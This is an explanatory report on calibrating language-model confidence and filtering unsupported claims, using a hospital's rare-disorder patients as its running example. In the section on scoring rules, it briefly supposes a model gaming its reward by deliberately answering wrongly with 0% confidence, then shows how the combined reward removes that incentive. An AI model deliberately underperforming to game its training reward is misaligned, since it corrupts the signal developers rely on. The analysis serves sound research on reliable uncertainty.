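They repeatedly split each set of prompts in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The average results were close to the target, but individual results varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Each half had 25 prompts, the same as the number of patients with the disorder at the hospital.

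Removing claims one at a time can damage an argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that judging claims independently works for biographies but not for reasoning, where each step depends on earlier ones. An alternative, *coherent factuality*, keeps a step only if the remaining text still supports it, but this requires knowing which steps depend on which. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) changes how the model generates the text instead of deleting claims afterwards. It reports that this gives more useful output at the same factuality target, especially when claims depend on one another.

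### Filtering with a guarantee for each group

With a single threshold, the 95% guarantee holds on average over all prompts. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the regression of Gibbs and colleagues to this filter so that the guarantee holds in every listed group. They tested it on biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by the number of views each person's Wikipedia page received in one month. A response counted as a success if it had at most three false claims.

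The single threshold's error rate varied with the popularity of the page, while the group method's error rate stayed close to the target at every level of popularity. The group method kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. The rarest group made up 1.5% of the people, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration cases. The hospital has less than a third as many cases of the disorder, and the published results combine 200 random splits, so they don't show what a hospital could expect from one small sample.

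High targets can leave little text. On medical questions, a filter with a 90% target kept an average of 24% of the claims, or 39% after the researchers optimized the score. They therefore also developed a version that chooses a different target for each prompt, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that target to the user. For a question about shingles vaccination, a 90% target removed most of the response, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. If q(X) is the reported probability, the guarantee for each group G and each range I of probabilities is

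P(no false claims | q(X) ∈ I, X ∈ G) = E[ q(X) | q(X) ∈ I, X ∈ G ]

For example, among similar prompts with reported probabilities between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% of the responses are free of errors. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds on average over calibration samples. It also requires a separate term in the regression for each combination of group and range. With five ranges, the hospital would have about five cases per range for patients with the disorder.

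Later methods have the same aim. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a guarantee for each group, given exchangeable data. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt, and finds this more reliable in subgroups than a single threshold.

### Biographies before and after correction

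In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) tested confidence numbers and filters on biographies of 8,541 people. They used two small language models and 77 overlapping groups defined by attributes such as gender, nationality and the number of facts about the person in Wikidata, a public database.

The next table compares Platt scaling with a version that adds a term for each group. It shows the root-mean-square gaps, in percentage points, between the confidence in individual claims and their accuracy for one of the models.

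| People described | Without groups | With groups |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Few Wikidata facts, from Europe or the Middle East | 24.1 | 7.9 |
| Few Wikidata facts, women | 15.6 | 5.8 |
| Few Wikidata facts, not professional athletes | 16.3 | 3.6 |
| Few Wikidata facts, professional athletes | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Women without an entry in the film database IMDb | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The correction helped most with people who have little information online and so probably appear less often in the models' training data. Results got slightly worse for some groups, but their gaps were small to begin with.

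Improvements in filtering were smaller. At a 90% target, adding group terms reduced the coverage error for people with few Wikidata facts from 5.6 to 1.7 points, but increased it from 1.5 to 2.9 points for people from the Asia-Pacific region who weren't professional athletes.

### Predicting the correction for a new topic

A hospital might want reliable confidence numbers for a new clinic before anyone has graded answers there. *Few-shot recalibration* tries to provide them from a handful of unlabelled questions. The developer trains a second model on many topics with graded answers. For each topic, this model takes a few questions and the language model's confidence in its answers, without the grades, and learns to predict a curve that converts confidence into accuracy. It can then predict a curve for a new topic.

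For example, it may have learned that the language model's answers at 80% confidence are right 90% of the time for common heart conditions, but only 60% of the time for rare genetic ones. If questions from the new clinic resemble those about the genetic conditions, it will lower the confidence.

This is a prediction, not a guarantee, because unlabelled questions can't show how accurate the answers are at the new clinic, just as unlabelled records couldn't fix the thresholds after a joint shift. Even if the topic is chosen at random, good results on past topics only support a claim about the average topic.

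The hospital can still use the predicted curve to choose a confidence threshold, then test that threshold by grading new answers and counting the errors, as it would for any other answering rule.

### When real questions differ from the benchmark

All these guarantees assume that new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts. Detommaso and colleagues warn that theirs doesn't cover adversarial prompts. Cherian and colleagues note that users' questions can change over time, and that their method protects only against prespecified changes in the mix of prompts.

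Fedorova and colleagues measured what happens when this assumption fails by fitting corrections on one benchmark and applying them to another with the same language model. The table shows Brier errors for four of the twelve combinations.

| Fitted on → used on | No correction | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both | Both, refitted on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
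| MMLU → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.163 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 0.109 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.112 |

Corrections transferred well between the two similar exams but badly between MMLU and PopQA. The model answered 83% of MMLU questions correctly and only 21% of PopQA questions, so a correction that suited one made confidence far too high or too low on the other. Reporting 21% confidence for every PopQA answer would have given an error of 0.166, lower than that of any correction fitted on MMLU.

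Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the error in all twelve combinations. Using reasoning groups alone lowered it further in eleven, perhaps because signs of doubt mean much the same on any benchmark, while topics from one benchmark may not fit another's questions. Reasoning groups are therefore a sensible addition when the hospital expects its questions to change, but even a correction that transfers better needs new graded answers before it can support a guarantee.

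### When the grader is wrong

A guarantee that claims are correct only guarantees that the grader accepts them. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers, so they labeled the data themselves. Larger studies usually use language models as graders. In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the responses and also judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and another language model had written some of the references. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes factuality scores that can come from a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. A fixed cutoff on these scores determines which claims count as correct, so a different cutoff would change which claims qualify.

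Suppose the grader misses a false claim in a fraction e of a group's filtered responses. If the filter meets its target according to the grader, then

P(no false claims | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α − e

If the grader wrongly accepts 1% of the claims that remain, and each response has ten, it could miss an error in up to 10% of responses. The guarantee would then drop from 95% to 85%. Wrongly rejecting true claims only makes the filter stricter.

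Confidence numbers have a similar problem. If the system is right for 60% of a group and the grader accepts all of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, measured accuracy is 68%. Multicalibration would then set the group's average confidence at 68%. The error may be larger for rare groups if the grader has as little information about them as the model does.

The hospital could have an automatic grader check responses about all roughly 1,000 unlabelled patients with the disorder and set a threshold from the results. If specialists then regraded 59 new filtered responses and found no missed errors, e would be at most 5% with 95% confidence, which leaves an average guarantee of 90%. Alternatively, the specialists could grade 59 unfiltered responses and set the threshold directly from those. That would support a 95% guarantee, but the threshold would be the highest of the 59 scores,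 so the filter would probably remove more claims.

### When the vendor updates the model

A new version of a language model can give different answers, confidence values and reasoning for the same doctors' questions, so the old thresholds no longer have a guarantee. A newer model might make fewer mistakes overall but state the remaining ones more confidently, and the filter would let more of them through. It might also express doubt less often, which would change what the reasoning groups mean.

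To recalibrate for a new version of the model, the hospital can reuse its questions, but it has to generate and grade new answers. This costs little if software tests can do the grading, but is expensive if specialists have to. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor to keep a fixed version available, and should recalibrate before switching to a new one.

### More answers do not mean more patients

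If the hospital asked a language model ten questions about each of its 25 patients with the disorder, it would have 250 graded answers, but answers about the same patient tend to share errors. For a guarantee that covers new patients, Lee and colleagues' method for grouped data gives each existing patient a total weight of 1/26, however many questions the hospital asks. At a 95% target, the hospital therefore needs at least 19 patients, not just 19 answers.

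The hospital's 25 patients with the disorder are enough to set up a separate filter for them, but its threshold would be the highest confidence of any false claim about them. If even one false claim had high confidence, the filter could remove almost every claim from future responses about patients with the disorder.

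## Whether a language model's own stated confidence holds for rare groups

The corrections described so far use graded answers to adjust a language model's confidence. A doctor who asks the model how sure it is gets the unadjusted number. If the model states 90% confidence in an answer about a patient with the inherited disorder, none of the earlier guarantees applies to that number. Its usefulness depends on how the model produced it and how well such numbers have matched actual accuracy in other settings.

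### Stated confidence, token probability and agreement

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Researchers measure its confidence in several ways:

- *Stated* (or verbalized) confidence is a number or phrase the model writes, such as "90%" or "fairly sure".
- *Token probability* is the probability the model gave to the text of its answer.
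- *Agreement* is the fraction of repeated attempts at a question that give the same answer.

Token probability measures how likely the model was to write certain words, not how likely the answer is to be right. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues point out that many strings of words can express the same answer. A model that is certain of a diagnosis may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Training on human preferences distorts these probabilities further. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem of wording, because each answer is a single letter.

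Agreement has a different weakness on questions with several correct answers. For *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The table shows average results for one model, LLaMA-3.1-70B.

| | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
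| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| Agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% |

Agreement among the model's attempts was close to its accuracy when only one answer was right. With six right answers, the model was more accurate, but its attempts were split among several of them, so agreement fell. For a group of patients whose questions often have several good answers, the model would therefore look less reliable than it is. Its stated confidence was above 90% in both columns, which was far too high.

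### Hard questions and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 models on six sets of English questions. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind today's best. On average, they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

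The average hides both underconfidence and overconfidence. On a reading test, GPT-o3 was right 98% of the time, but its stated confidence was 76%. On logic puzzles from a law school exam, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time, but its stated confidence was 86%. Only 86 puzzles remained in that test after the researchers removed unusable ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*. Confidence changes less than accuracy, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

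To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The model guessed the person's age at death and stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers took the true probability from US life tables. For the one-year window, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year window, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

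The five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, adjusted to harder questions much better than the six ordinary chat models. When the best achievable accuracy on a question fell by 30 points, overconfidence grew by about 22 points for chat models and 5 points for reasoning models. Some of that advantage may come from memory, since about 71% of the answers from both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong evidence that the model already knew the life tables. The effect persisted in answers without signs of this knowledge.

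If questions about the inherited disorder are harder than average, the hard-easy effect would make stated confidence too high for those patients. The life-expectancy task may even understate the problem, because a one-year window is obviously harder than a 20-year one, whereas a patient's record may give the model no clue that its usual reasoning doesn't apply.

Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two measures had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was usually slightly better. However, the models wrote out their reasoning first. Once that reasoning names an answer, the token probability of that answer rises, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

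### Nationality and language

In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the agreement between repeated answers. Confidence matched accuracy well overall and for Americans and French people, but very poorly for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Confidence was also less accurate for people with few links from other Wikipedia pages.

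Their *grouping loss* measures errors that cancel out in an overall calibration check. The Brier error splits into three parts:

Brier error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss compares each confidence value with the average accuracy of the answers that received it. Grouping loss measures how much the true probability of being correct varies among answers given the same confidence value. The remaining loss comes from uncertainty that no confidence value could remove.

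For the birth dates, the estimated grouping loss was only 0.0021, despite large errors for some nationalities. The estimate is a lower bound, but even a loss this small can include a large error for a small group. A 20-point error for 5% of people would contribute only 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002.

Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree to sort questions into eight groups by the model's internal representation of them, and corrected the confidence scores in each group separately. In the best case, for questions about who composed a piece of music, the Brier error was 0.266, compared with 0.341 after an ordinary correction. For birth dates with agreement-based confidence, it fell only from 0.1025 to 0.1021.

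Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, studied models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in more than 100 languages. They measured confidence from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions translated by people. The table gives results for 15 languages. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bins by confidence. The AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 means guessing).

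| Model family | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, other languages | AUC, English | AUC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 points | 23.1 points | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
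| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Calibration was worse outside English for every family except Olmo3, which was poorly calibrated in English too. The gap was smaller for Qwen3 than for Qwen2.5, possibly because Qwen3's training data covered 119 languages and Qwen2.5's covered 29. On a second benchmark with 122 languages, LLaMA3's confidence was generally less reliable in languages with fewer web pages.

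The exact calibration errors for LLaMA3 are doubtful, though. In Chinese, it has a reported accuracy of 23%, a calibration error of 42 points, and an AUC of 0.51. These figures imply a Brier error of about 0.35, but the reported value is 0.20, so at least one of the measures must be wrong or defined differently. The AUC gap is firmer evidence because AUC is higher in English for all eight families.

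Even a low calibration error can be misleading. LLaMA3's calibration error in Yoruba was only 8 points, but its accuracy on four-option questions was 27%, barely better than guessing. Its confidence was fairly close to its accuracy on average but, with an AUC of 0.58, was little help in deciding which answers to trust.

A hospital that looked only at the average error would not notice a gap between languages. If 99.5% of its questions were in English and 0.5% in Bengali, LLaMA3's reported errors of 4.6 points in English and 24.9 in Bengali would average 4.7 points.

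### When confidence decides who gets the better model

Confidence can also determine how much computing power a question receives. In *confidence-based routing*, a small model answers first, and the questions it answers least confidently go to a larger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with three pairs of models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. It measured confidence as the difference in token probability between the top two options.

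In topic classification and reading comprehension, the small models' low confidence was moderately good at identifying errors that the larger models would correct (AUCs of 0.705 and 0.612). On knowledge and reasoning questions, the AUC was 0.510, so choosing questions at random would have worked about as well. The larger models could have corrected many of these errors, but the small models were often confident when they were wrong.

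With a single confidence cutoff for all languages, the share of questions passed to the larger model also differed between languages by up to 30.33 percentage points. Passing on the same share from each language removed this gap with little effect on overall accuracy. The models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so these numbers may not apply to large commercial systems. But the gap came from comparing confidence across languages without checking that it meant the same thing in each, and a hospital could make that mistake with any model.

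### Why a scoring rule rewards truthful confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Reasoning models usually learn by *reinforcement learning*, where the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of stated confidence, so it doesn't discourage the model from guessing and sounding certain.

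Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

a − (q − a)²

Suppose the answer has a true probability p of being right. The expected penalty is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = (q−p)² + p(1−p)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated number, so the expected penalty is lowest when q equals p. A penalty with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 85% instead of 60% adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the expected penalty.

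A model could also reduce the penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. The combined reward removes the incentive to do this. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1−p) = p², which rises with p. A logarithmic penalty, another common proper scoring rule, would not remove the incentive. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

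### What a group of 0.5% adds to the score

In principle, the rule rewards the right number for every question, including those about rare patients. But training minimizes an average. If the model is overconfident by 25 points for every patient with the disorder, and they make up 0.5% of cases, the average penalty rises by only

0.005 × 0.25² = 0.0003

A 1.8-point error for everyone else would raise the Brier error by about the same amount. In one of Damani and colleagues' experiments, the new reward lowered the Brier error from 0.37 to 0.21, a change about 500 times as large.

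As with share-weighted calibration error, a good overall result therefore guarantees very little for the group.

A developer could give the group more weight in the reward. In a training set of 20,000 questions, the group would have about 100. Giving those 100 as much total weight as the other 19,900 would strengthen the incentive, but the model might memorize them instead of learning how reliable it is on new questions from the group.

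### How the training transfers to unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions, so that the model would often lack the information needed to answer. In a second experiment, they trained it on mathematics problems. The table shows calibration errors, in percentage points, on the kind of task used in training and on unfamiliar tasks.

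| Training task | Reward | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-paragraph questions | No reward training | 53 | 40 |
| | Correctness only | 37 | 46 |
| | Correctness and confidence | 3 | 21 |
| Mathematics | No reward training | 39 | 45 |
| | Correctness only | 26 | 49 |
| | Correctness and confidence | 10 | 25 |

Training for confidence helped in every comparison, and accuracy stayed about the same. But the error in stated confidence was 3 points on familiar questions and 21 on unfamiliar ones. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are often still high, and that the model may state high confidence in several contradictory answers to one question.

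For a rare group, the results on unfamiliar tasks may be the better guide. The training data may include few patients with the disorder, and the model may not learn from other patients how often it is wrong about this group.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found one reason for the remaining errors. They sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong.

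This matters because reinforcement learning only rewards or penalizes what the model writes. The researchers proved that the learning signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it. If the model writes "95%" almost every time, it gets little training on "40%", even when "40%" would earn a higher reward. With one response to each of 20,000 training questions, a group making up 0.5% of the questions would supply 100 responses. If those responses followed the same pattern, fewer than five would state confidence below 50%.

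Their solution, CalibSFT, comes before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and replaces the confidence stated in each response with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It then trains the model on equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, so that the model learns to use the whole scale. The table shows calibration errors for Qwen3-8B with and without this step, in percentage points, averaged over eight benchmarks. The model was trained on mathematics.

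| Later confidence training | Mathematics | Mathematics, CalibSFT first | General reasoning | General reasoning, CalibSFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 14.2 | 46.9 | 25.5 |
| RLCR (Damani and colleagues' method) | 14.5 | 8.6 | 31.2 | 18.2 |
| ReDoubt | 16.9 | 14.3 | 24.0 | 18.9 |
| CoCA | 20.0 | 18.5 | 24.1 | 18.9 |
| DCPO | 12.2 | 10.4 | 32.4 | 17.3 |
| C3RL | 28.1 | 14.4 | 48.0 | 17.4 |

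CalibSFT helped all five methods, but the error on general reasoning never fell below 17 points. Without CalibSFT, confidence barely fell as problems got harder, even after RLCR training. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that trained models use only a handful of confidence values, and give the same ones to right and wrong answers. Their method reserves two special tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence, instead of a number written by the model. It trains that probability directly towards the observed results. This gave the best accuracy and calibration in their tests on mathematics and code. The training still minimizes average squared error, so the 0.5% group has no more weight than before.

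### Facts that appear once in the training data

There is also a theoretical reason to expect more errors about rare subjects. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose 20% of the statements in the training data are facts that appear exactly once. A classical result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, then implies that about 20% of future statements from the same source will be facts that the data did not contain.
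2. A model that imitates the source accurately must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen.
3. The data don't show which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones.
4. Nearly all of the 20% is therefore false.

For n training documents, with probability at least 99% over the draw of the training data, the theorem gives

rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n

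where M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, F is the number of true facts and H is the number of possible false ones. With a million documents, 100,000 false statements for every true one and a perfectly calibrated model, an M of 20% gives a rate of at least 19%.

The theorem assumes that each training document contains at most one such fact and no errors, that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, and that the model writes freely rather than answering a question. "Calibrated" here refers to how often the model generates statements compared with how often they occur in the source, not to the confidence it states. A model could therefore make many errors about rare diseases and still attach the right confidence to each answer.

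Kalai and Vempala stress that their result doesn't make false statements inevitable. It gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times or follow from rules, such as arithmetic. Further training can reduce false statements but make the model less calibrated in their sense, and a model can look facts up. The bound is also uninformative for a kind of fact with fewer than 49 training documents, because the last term then exceeds 1. But information about a rare disorder is more likely to appear only once than information about flu, and Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models make up more about rare conditions.

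### Saying "I don't know"

A model can also avoid a false statement by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extended their analysis to models that answer questions. They showed that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even with error-free data, including in models that reason or search for information. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that tests that count only right answers then encourage guessing. On such a test, "I don't know" earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average.

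Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for an error. If an error costs k points, answering is worthwhile only when

p − k(1−p) > 0, or p > k/(1+k)

With k = 19, the model should answer only if it has more than a 95% chance of being right.

This rule depends on the model's own estimate of p. If the model estimates a 95% chance of being right for patients with the disorder but is right for only 70% of them, each answer loses an average of 5 points compared with abstaining, yet the average score over all patients falls by only 0.025. The proposal discourages guessing in general but doesn't ensure that the model's estimate is accurate for rare patients.

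### Objections to the once-seen-facts argument

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) questions how precisely the original bound can predict error rates. In its experiments, the contributions of once-seen facts and miscalibration varied widely with the model's type, its size and the data, so it treats the theorem as a guide to the direction of an effect. It also notes that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown.

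*Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must make some false statements from the claim that its rate of false statements is close to the share of facts unseen in training. Both claims depend on how rare true facts are among possible statements. Without the assumption that unseen facts have similar probabilities, one version of the bound on the false-statement rate becomes useless once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per true fact. With 100,000 unseen statements per fact, that would happen at about 100,000 documents, far fewer than a modern model is trained on.

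The basic argument still holds despite these objections, because a model still can't learn an arbitrary fact from data that don't contain it. But the hospital can't use the bound to calculate how often the model will be wrong about the disorder, so it has to measure that by grading the model's answers.

### Using a stated number as evidence

Suppose the model states an average confidence of 85% for the 25 calibration patients with the disorder and is correct for 15 of them. Its accuracy in the group is probably between 39% and 79% (a 95% confidence interval), which would make it overconfident by 6 to 46 points. The hospital has good evidence that the stated confidence is too high, but it would need to grade more answers to estimate the gap precisely.

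Stated confidence may still be useful as a score. If the model tends to state higher confidence for right answers about these patients than for wrong ones, the hospital can use that confidence to set a threshold or fit a correction, as in the last section. The guarantee then comes from the graded answers, so it would hold even if every stated number were far too high. If the model states 95% for right and wrong answers alike, no correction based on that number can separate them. The hospital could then report only the group's overall accuracy, or look for a better score, such as agreement or features of the model's reasoning.

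If a vendor trains the model on the 25 graded cases to make its confidence more accurate, the hospital will need to grade new cases to check the result.
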